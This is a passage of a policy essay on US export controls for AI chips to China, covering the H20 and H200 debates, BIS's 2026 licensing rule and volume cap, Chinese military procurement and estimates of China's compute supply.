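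Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* bears more directly on step 4. He calls the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development", because a country that could import only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. He argues that banning it would change the policy's aim from stopping China from building such models to holding back its wider growth. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* disagrees, arguing that reasoning models, AI agents and automated research have made inference a driver of new capabilities. Step 4 is much more plausible for the H20 if Leicht is right on this point.

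Americans could ignore the H20 because they had access to better chips, so low American demand does not help to settle that dispute. A better comparison is with the chips that Chinese companies could otherwise have bought. In April 2025, IFP estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, was about 60% as fast as the H100 at inference. By IFP's figures, the H20 was about twice as fast as the best Chinese alternative at inference, which Chinese companies badly needed to do.

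### A games console bound for Chile

The industry's case is strongest for a consumer chip going to a country under no arms embargo. For example, a PlayStation 5 Pro shipped to Chile would have needed a licence under the September version of the GAIN AI Act, because its processor appears to meet the thresholds in that version and Chile is outside the exempt country groups.

That licence would have done nothing for American supply. Americans would have had first refusal only if Chile counted as a "country of concern".

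The case for denying a licence is also weak. BIS's rules do not control a consumer chip of this speed under entry 3A090, even when it goes to China. Someone in Chile could resell the console to a Chinese buyer, but a processor soldered into a console is poorly suited to an AI data centre. A fast gaming graphics card would be a harder case, because a buyer can install it in a server, but BIS already controls such cards once their TPP reaches 4,800.

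So Neuffer was right about consoles, but the risk is low because of the type of product and its destination. It has nothing to do with limited American demand, since many Americans buy PlayStations. The October rewrite of the bill reflected both factors by dropping consumer chips and destinations like Chile, while still covering the H20.

### When an unwanted chip uses scarce capacity

Even if no American wants a chip, making it may use up production capacity for chips that Americans do want. The GAIN sponsors had this in mind when they required sellers to certify that an export would not reduce production capacity for American customers. If they were right, step 3 fails too, because a rule about supply can protect Americans who would never buy the exported chip.

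IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) works out when this happens. For chips already in stock, an export takes supply from Americans only if at least one of them would have bought the chips at the price offered to the Chinese buyer. For new chips, three things must be true:

- The chip shares at least one manufacturing input with chips for American customers.
- That input is scarce.
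- The manufacturer would otherwise have used it to serve American customers.

IFP applied this to the H200, which few people were buying by 2026. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 units in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025.

IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive Americans of chips. But Americans still had a use for H200s, even though sales were slow. Cloud companies were renting out nearly all their Hopper chips, and the median hourly rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while US online prices ranged from $30,000 to $34,000. Some Americans might have bought at the Chinese price, although large customers may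 already have been paying less. BIS would need Nvidia's private order and price data to find out.

The evidence on new production is much stronger. An H200 needs three things that more advanced chips also need: processing time in TSMC's advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's machines are largely interchangeable between these products, since its recent manufacturing processes share 85–90% of their tools. The overlap in memory is even closer. The H200 and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, use the same kind of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If memory is the limit, the trade-off is:

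100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks

600,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Each B200 has roughly 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200. IFP therefore estimates that Americans would lose about 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output and that every memory stack would otherwise have gone into a B200.

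Nvidia's decisions suggest the trade-off is real. It made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand. It is less clear who loses when capacity shifts to chips for China. If Nvidia uses factory time it has already booked, buyers of its newer chips wait longer. If it obtains extra capacity, Google's AI chip programme or Apple could lose out. If it were Apple, Americans would wait for phones and laptops.

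These inputs remained scarce throughout 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, packaging and TSMC's two most advanced processes were still in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (Evertiq, 2026).

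Thomas Howell, who had argued against the GAIN AI Act that there was no chip shortage, now writes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) that AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory is causing serious shortages across industries. He also warns that the investment this demand encourages could later lead to overcapacity. If it does, exporting a chip that Americans don't want would no longer take much memory from them, and the supply argument would weaken even if the chip remained just as useful to China.

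Electricity complicates the third condition, because extra B200s may sit idle if American data centres cannot power them. Brookings quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, who said in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later move to chips. IFP cites Microsoft's statement in January 2026 that demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply. A shortage of either chips or power could explain this, so Nvidia's decision to move capacity to Vera Rubin is better evidence that American buyers were waiting for chips.

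The capacity argument does not apply to an H20 that is already in a warehouse, because refusing the export cannot recover the factory time. It is weak for chips made in old factories with ordinary memory. It also applies equally to other countries, since a German order takes as much capacity as a Chinese one. The same reasoning could support rationing exports of gaming cards, because Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some of them by 30–40% to free memory for AI chips. Scarce capacity gives the government a reason to care about exports of a chip that US buyers do not want, but only the aim of denying China computing power explains why it should treat Chinese orders differently from German ones.

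### The January 2026 rule

A January 2026 BIS rule made American supply a condition of selling the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and less powerful controlled chips to China. In the press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule moves applications to case-by-case review if they meet conditions that mix the two purposes.

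| Condition | What the rule requires | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ceilings | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Denial |
| US availability | The chip is on sale in the United States, and the seller reports how many it has shipped there | Supply |
| No harm to US supply | No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity from American users | Supply |
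| Volume cap | Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of US shipments of the same chip | Both |
| Buyer checks | No military or weapons use, and screening of customers who use the chips remotely | Denial |
| US testing | An independent American laboratory confirms the chip's specifications | Denial |

An application without the required certification goes back to a presumption of denial. This is slightly softer than the GAIN AI Act, which would have required BIS to refuse it. The rule also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips sent to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026), so a chip made in Taiwan must presumably enter the United States for testing first. It then becomes subject to a 25% tariff, which is how the government collects its share of the sale.

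#### Can a seller meet the supply condition?

To meet the supply condition, the seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders for any of its "advanced-node" chips, allowing for normal lead times. IFP points out that this category includes gaming processors. Read literally, the rule could block a shipment of H200s to China because it would delay an American order for gaming cards.

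Neuffer had called the GAIN certification virtually impossible to make, and critics of chip exports now say much the same about this one. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that sellers cannot credibly promise to leave American supply unaffected when factories and memory makers already have more orders than they can fill. McGuire writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that faithful enforcement would probably block most or all exports. He adds that Commerce would struggle to prove that a seller knowingly made a false certification.

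These objections are strongest for newly made chips. A seller with hundreds of thousands of H200s already in stock might truthfully certify that exporting them would not delay any American buyer, as long as no American wanted them at the same price. Low American demand helps the exporter in this case, much as SIA's argument suggests.

Much depends on how closely BIS examines what sellers tell it. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that he had been pressing staff to approve sales faster.

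#### What the cap means for a chip with few American buyers

The 50% cap treats low demand very differently. BIS measures it against all shipments of the same chip to American customers for use in the United States, from the chip's commercial launch to the date of the application. It identifies "the same chip" by its speed, memory, connections and power use, so a company cannot count sales of a faster chip towards the cap for a slower one. The rule compares total TPP, but for identical chips this comes to the same thing as counting them:

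maximum exports = 0.5 × US shipments since launch

No public figure gives the H200's cap exactly, because Nvidia does not publish sales in enough detail. The main estimates start from about two million H200s sold worldwide and differ mostly over how many went to American users:

- IFP assumes 2.1 million sales and an American share of 75%, which gives a cap of about 787,500.
- CNAS assumes 2 million sales and an American share of 85%, which gives 850,000.
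- McGuire takes American sales alone to be around 2 million, which gives about 1 million.

AMD sold far fewer MI325Xs, roughly 79,200 worldwide through late 2025, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. IFP uses that estimate to calculate a cap of just under 30,000. The lower cap reflects AMD's weaker sales, not how dangerous the chip is.

The cap allows China 5,000 units of a chip if Americans have bought 10,000, but none if Americans have never bought it. A chip designed only for China could therefore never qualify for case-by-case review, however weak it was. The cap does not appear to apply to the H20, the obvious example of such a chip, because the H20 falls outside entry 3A090 and needs a licence under the government's separate notice to Nvidia.

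But a chip that was once popular can still be exported in large numbers after Americans stop buying it, because the cap counts every American shipment since launch. H200 sales had nearly stopped by the end of 2025, yet earlier sales still allow exports of roughly 800,000 chips or more. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects sales on this scale to improve China's AI capabilities dramatically.

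Under the cap, the H200 gets an export allowance of several hundred thousand chips, while a controlled chip with a fraction of its speed and no American sales gets none. This difference is hard to justify solely as a way to protect American supply, because a chip without American buyers should be among the easiest to export, provided that making it takes no scarce capacity. It is also hard to justify solely as a way to deny China computing power, because a slow chip should then be easier to export than a fast one.

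BIS's stated aim is to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. A cap based on American sales serves that aim for each chip model, and it discourages companies from designing chips for China that fall just within the rules. But past American purchases are a poor guide to what Chinese buyers could do with the chips.

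## How could AI chips sold to China threaten US security?

AI chips are not weapons, so anyone who defends licensing on security grounds has to explain how a sale could lead to later harm. That explanation is a chain of claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Chips sold to China add to the compute available there | Buyers could not have got as much compute from Huawei, smugglers or data centres abroad |
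| More compute leads to better models and wider use of them | Chinese developers are short of chips, rather than talent, data or electricity |
| China's military, spies or state hackers use those models or chips | Purchases and working systems, as well as plans and research papers |
| That use gives China an advantage | A gain that the United States cannot easily match or counter |

BIS reasoned this way in its November 2026 rule on remote access. It wrote that advanced compute could train and run models that help a rival develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. BIS calls these models "Super Intelligence", the US government's current official term for AI in general.

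Chinese companies' own statements support the claim that compute matters. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. A company that has fallen behind for other reasons might also blame a chip shortage, but the effort Chinese buyers put into getting restricted chips suggests the shortage is real.

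The claim about military advantage is the hardest to prove. Feith cites Israel's strikes on Iranian commanders and nuclear officials in 2025, and Ukraine's drone attack on aircraft deep inside Russia, as signs of a new kind of precise warfare. He does not say how much AI contributed to either operation or how much compute it took, so these examples are weak evidence that data-centre chips would decide a future conflict.

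*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, describes the aim as delaying and degrading China's ability to train and use advanced models. If that is the aim, advocates don't need to show that the United States can stop Chinese AI altogether. The main benefit would be time, which is worth more if the United States uses it to adopt AI faster or prepare defences.

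### Sixteen chips or a hundred thousand

Some military uses need very few chips. In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for 16 Nvidia H100s. McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the request in the PLA's public procurement notices and describe it in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The larger model has 70 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 70 gigabytes and fit in the 80-gigabyte memory of a single H100.

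A limit on total sales would barely affect a buyer this small. The January 2026 rule allows China to buy roughly 800,000 H200s. Even if BIS cut that number by 99%, 8,000 chips would remain, 500 times as many as the laboratory wanted. Stopping the purchase would require checking who receives each chip, even in very small orders.

Other threats depend on the total amount of compute in a country. These include training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and running huge numbers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more (The New York Times, *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026). If one chip could run ten agents at once, a million agents would need 100,000 chips, whether they were looking for weaknesses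 in foreign computer networks or doing research to improve the next model. Research may need more chips, because the agents' experiments also use compute.

| Use | Rough number of chips | Main way to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling radar and infrared characteristics | 16 | Checks on buyers and resellers |
| Simulating structures and fluid flow | 24 | Checks on buyers and resellers |
| Cracking passwords on four servers | 32, at eight chips per server | Checks on buyers and resellers |
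| Training or running a frontier AI system | 100,000 or more | A limit on total compute |
| Running a million agents | 100,000, at ten agents per chip | A limit on total compute |

The first three rows describe real Chinese requests or contracts. Cyber operations can fall into either group, because a single unit can crack passwords with a few servers, but searching thousands of networks at once takes far more servers.

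A small military unit can also benefit from a large civilian project. Once DeepSeek has trained a model and published its weights, the PLA can download it and run it on a few chips. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies therefore slows the military. This is the best reason to think that limiting total sales would affect small users, although the effect would be indirect and take time. The effect would also be weaker if the PLA could download equally good models from other countries. For example, the 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model that the laboratory requested was probably one that DeepSeek had built on Llama, a model published by the American company Meta.

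BIS's November 2026 rule deals mainly with large-scale uses. Its remote-access control applies only to "significant volumes" of compute, which probably doesn't cover a customer renting eight chips. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. That is a reasonable judgement about the use, but the same chips can usually run other AI models, so the exemption is safe only to the extent that BIS can check what a data centre is doing.

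### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The best public evidence of military demand comes from the PLA's procurement notices. McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related documents and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some, but not all, of these chips were under US export controls. The PLA mostly tried to buy chips directly, but some units wanted to rent American compute. In July 2024, one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

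The notices also describe what the PLA wants to do with Chinese models:

- A unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Another request was for a system that used DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles.
- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

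McFaul and Bresnick write that many of the models the PLA wants, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. This supports the view that chip exports can indirectly aid China's military, but a request for a system does not prove that it works or that the PLA has used it in operations.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examines more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them named specific AI chips. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some records date from before the United States restricted the chips, and one record can cover several chips or chips that never arrived, so these figures are not counts of smuggled chips.

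The largest contract in WireScreen's report was worth about $55 million, for a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers, at the National University of Defense Technology. If each node held eight AI chips, the cluster would have had about 3,800 chips. That is far more than a single laboratory typically orders, but less than 4% of the 100,000 chips Rizzo described.

The title of WireScreen's report overstates its evidence. The New York Times reports that the records include cases where suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but no proof of final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. The records are very good evidence that the PLA wanted the chips and that suppliers were willing to sell them, but weaker evidence of how many chips the PLA has.

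Costello also found signs that the controls had made buying harder. Tenders failed, suppliers ran short, and military buyers lowered their requirements or turned to shell companies and rented compute. By his account, the PLA took about a year to adapt. Some of the buyers had operational roles. In January 2024, for example, a military cyber unit sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

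Records from 2026 show that small purchases have continued. Baptista (2026) reports in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for about $123,000. The university researches military aircraft and missiles. Since 2001 it has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that face extra licensing restrictions, and BIS normally denies licences for chips going there.

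The two H200s were for the university's management school, an unlikely place for missile design. Other contracts are more worrying. In January the university's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each to adapt and train AI models, and in April another institute bought access to at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Baptista adds that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. This makes delivery more likely, though the records contain little information about where the chips came from.

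*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million in total. C4ADS treats academic buyers as a way for chips to reach the military, but some of its examples have only a loose military connection. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, issued a tender for chips to help control a container terminal remotely. Its military connection was that it had supplied an institute belonging to a state shipbuilder that does defence work.

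Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and tenders and found that the PLA and its affiliates still used and sought Nvidia chips, including restricted models. It could not tell whether they had stockpiled the chips before the controls began.

In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reports that Moolenaar based the claim about technical help on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. The help came before the military use, so the claim does not imply that Nvidia knowingly assisted the PLA, but it does show how ordinary support for a commercial customer can end up benefiting a military.

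The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply organisations that have PLA ties or are on the Entity List. These offers may not have led to sales, but they give BIS a good reason to look closely at resellers.

### What the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies means

In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The name suggests that these companies make weapons or take orders from the PLA, but the legal definition is broader. As JD Supra, a legal publisher, sets it out, a company can qualify in either of two ways:

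- The PLA or another body under China's Central Military Commission owns or controls it, directly or indirectly, or the company acts on their behalf.
- The Pentagon identifies it as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military organisations.

The Pentagon placed Alibaba and Baidu in the military-civil fusion group, according to Herald Business. The Pentagon based these listings on direct or indirect ties to either China's industry ministry or the state body that oversees government-owned companies. To be listed, a company must also do business directly or indirectly in the United States. Ties to these state bodies can give the Chinese state influence over a company, but they do not show that the company has used American chips for military purposes.

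They also reveal little about how much work a company does for the PLA. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 suppliers, the leading ones were still state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties, but newer civilian firms also won contracts.

Being on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list has limited legal effects. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish the list. Another law bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies. A listing can damage a company's reputation, but it does not by itself ban the company from buying American chips. The Entity List matters much more for restricting those purchases.

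Recent court cases are another reason for caution. The Pentagon had successfully defended its listings until June 2026, helped by a legal standard that generally favours government agencies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). But in August a federal judge blocked it from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug research and manufacturing company. The Pentagon had mistaken the share of a state-linked fund's money invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November but kept the right to relist it. The order was preliminary, so it did not settle whether WuXi belonged on the list.

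Alibaba sued as well, arguing in its petition that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" (Associated Press, *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department*, 2026). In July a judge ordered the Pentagon to give the company a reprieve (Dent, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*, 2026). The dispute matters for chip policy because Alibaba was among the companies that ordered H20s in bulk. A listing is a reason for BIS to examine such a buyer carefully, but to show that the chips it buys would help the PLA, BIS would need evidence about the company's military contracts, its customers or the models it supplies.

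### Would China's military rely on American chips?

Nvidia argues that China's military has little reason to use its products. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that the military "simply can't rely" on American technology because the United States could restrict it at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power (Desmarais 2025, *China doesn't need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says*). Rizzo went further in 2026, telling The New York Times that China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare".

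If China's government gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) first claim on domestic chips, refusing an export licence may leave a civilian company short of compute while the military still gets what it wants. There is good evidence for part of this argument. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA documents required domestic technology, and some Chinese suppliers have won military contracts by offering systems with Huawei chips. The known military requests for Nvidia chips are also small compared with China's total needs.

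But Huang's point about reliability applies more to weapons than to research. A military would be unwise to build a missile around a foreign part that it may need to replace for decades. A research laboratory takes less risk in buying a server, because the chips will keep working even if the United States stops selling them. The PLA's continued requests for Nvidia hardware suggest that some of its units consider that risk acceptable.

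China has a reason to seek the best US AI chips because they outperform its own. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trailed the best from Nvidia and AMD. It said China was trying to get around US controls to obtain chips for AI-enabled weapons, command systems and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

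The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any, so large civilian sales could threaten US security even if Nvidia is right that the PLA could manage without its chips. If the military has first claim on domestic chips, imports for civilian companies make it easier for China to meet both military and civilian demand. Those companies can also use American chips to train models that the PLA later runs on Huawei hardware.

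### Does the case depend on superintelligence?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes a more general argument against strict controls. It starts from a question posed by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman about whether AI will soon approach superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly outperform people at all mental tasks, or level off for a long time.

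If superintelligence is only a few years away and requires the best chips, even a short delay for China could be enormously valuable, because the United States might get there first and gain a permanent economic and military lead. If progress has levelled off, a short delay is worth much less, because Chinese companies can catch up using cheaper methods and domestic chips. Meanwhile, American chipmakers lose sales in a huge market. Brookings favoured this second view in February 2026, writing that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming commodities. It therefore supported the looser policy on H200s.

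AI progress during the rest of 2026 has contradicted the idea of a plateau. By June, Feith was citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations. By December, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. These gains do not prove that superintelligence is close, and they may come from better methods as well as more compute. But they make it very hard to justify a policy that assumes AI has stopped improving quickly.

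The argument would have another problem even if progress had slowed. Brookings expected future gains to come from useful applications and gave Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as an example. Applications need compute too, especially when agents work for hours and thousands of people use them at once. A model that can find weaknesses in software could be a serious threat long before it outperforms people at everything, and a state with more chips could run more copies of it.

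Brookings is still right that the timeline affects how strict controls should be. Without a decisive breakthrough in sight, a year's delay would bring a temporary advantage, while the cost in lost sales could recur every year. A delay also matters more when models improve quickly. If progress is slow, a country that is a year behind may barely notice, but at the pace of 2026, its hackers and military planners could have much less capable tools.

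## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

Chinese companies get their compute from four sources:

compute available = licensed imports + Chinese-made chips + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

Refusing a licence directly reduces only China's licensed imports. The loss to China therefore depends on how many chips the United States licenses, how many of those arrive, and how much of the shortfall China makes up with smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips. Licence records and factory estimates now give reasonable figures for licensed imports and Chinese-made chips, but smuggled and rented chips are much harder to count.

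### What BIS approved and what arrived

The public rarely sees export licence applications. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish those for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

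Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the committee's figures for four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
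|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |

The four named buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so the 31% overstates how much BIS approved for companies already listed.

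Approval of a licence also doesn't mean that the chips have been delivered. In its summary of 11 May, BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Kessler said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under import licences that it grants case by case, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

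Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of what followed. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from sales of the H200 and related chips in China. At the reported Chinese price of about $27,000 per H200, that would be:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

That is about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The true figure would be lower if the revenue includes networking equipment or complete servers, and higher if large customers got a discount. Two days later Nvidia said it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", so the total may not rise much further for now.

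Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter. The H200 cannot explain all of that, because $2.4 billion would be 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue only if the total were about $25 billion, and it is far larger. Chinese customers evidently bought other products too, possibly including chips for data centres abroad.

### One chip in four

Critics saw the records as evidence of lax review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said that BIS appeared to have approved advanced chips "with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list had received over 30% of the chips sent to China, although that figure is for approvals, not shipments. The committee said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that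 Nvidia had named two suspected smuggling fronts in its applications, but he did not say whether BIS had approved sales involving them. The Information's report that Kessler had hurried his staff fits the critics' view.

Others thought BIS refused most of what companies wanted. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and was not approving everything "willy nilly". Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions and limited volumes. The Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in the January rule, and BIS said several agencies take part in each decision.

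Rasgon's arithmetic is right:

879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 ≈ 25.5%

The other 74.5% may include refusals as well as applications that BIS had returned for more information or had not yet decided by 11 May, so the 25.5% is not an approval rate in the usual sense.

The volume cap in the January rule probably explains much of the figure, because within four months of publishing the rule, BIS had approved about as many chips as the cap appeared to permit. Even if BIS had approved the first 880,000 chips without looking at the buyers, it could still have turned down three-quarters of the total.

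The one-in-four figure is therefore poor evidence of careful review. The share going to companies on the Pentagon's list doesn't prove the review was careless, because being listed may be a poor guide to a company's military work. Better evidence would be the reasons BIS gave for its refusals, the conditions it attached to approvals, and whether anyone inspected the receiving sites.

### Converting the approvals into H100-equivalents

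To compare these chips with Chinese ones, analysts convert both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total processing performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research group Epoch AI both use peak speed at 8 bits:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit speed ÷ H100's 8-bit speed)

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so each one counts as one H100. AMD lists the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each MI325X counts as about 1.32 H100s.

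The committee's total combines the two chips, but the mix makes little difference unless AMD's share is very large:

| Assumed mix of the 879,868 chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All H200s | 879,868 |
| 30,000 MI325Xs, the rest H200s | about 889,500 |
| All MI325Xs | about 1.16 million |

The middle row is the most realistic, because 30,000 is roughly AMD's limit under the cap. The last row is only an upper bound, far above AMD's actual sales. The approvals therefore come to about 0.89 million H100-equivalents. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia delivered only about 0.09 million.

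This unit ignores memory bandwidth, where the H200 leads the H100 by 43%, so it often understates the H200's value for inference.

### What China makes itself

Huawei produces roughly 80% of the AI compute made in China. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch calculated this from the number of chips that each of Huawei's memory sources could support. The estimate matches the number Huawei expects to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

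Those 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Each Ascend 950, Huawei's newest design, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.51 times as many as an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. The value for the 910C below is Epoch's total minus the value for the 950s.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
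|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | about 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | about 40,000 |

If Huawei accounts for 80% of the total, all Chinese chipmakers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (880,000 ÷ 0.8).

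In about four months, then, BIS approved sales of about as much compute as Huawei will make in a year, and about 80% of what the whole Chinese industry will make. The full amount would have nearly doubled China's supply of new compute from its own factories and licensed imports. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is fair for Nvidia. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so even the full 0.89 million H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of its output.

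The comparison hardly changes by memory bandwidth. The 879,868 approved chips, counted as H200s, can together read about 4.2 million terabytes a second. Huawei's 1.5 million chips can read only about 3.9 million, because many of them have slower memory.

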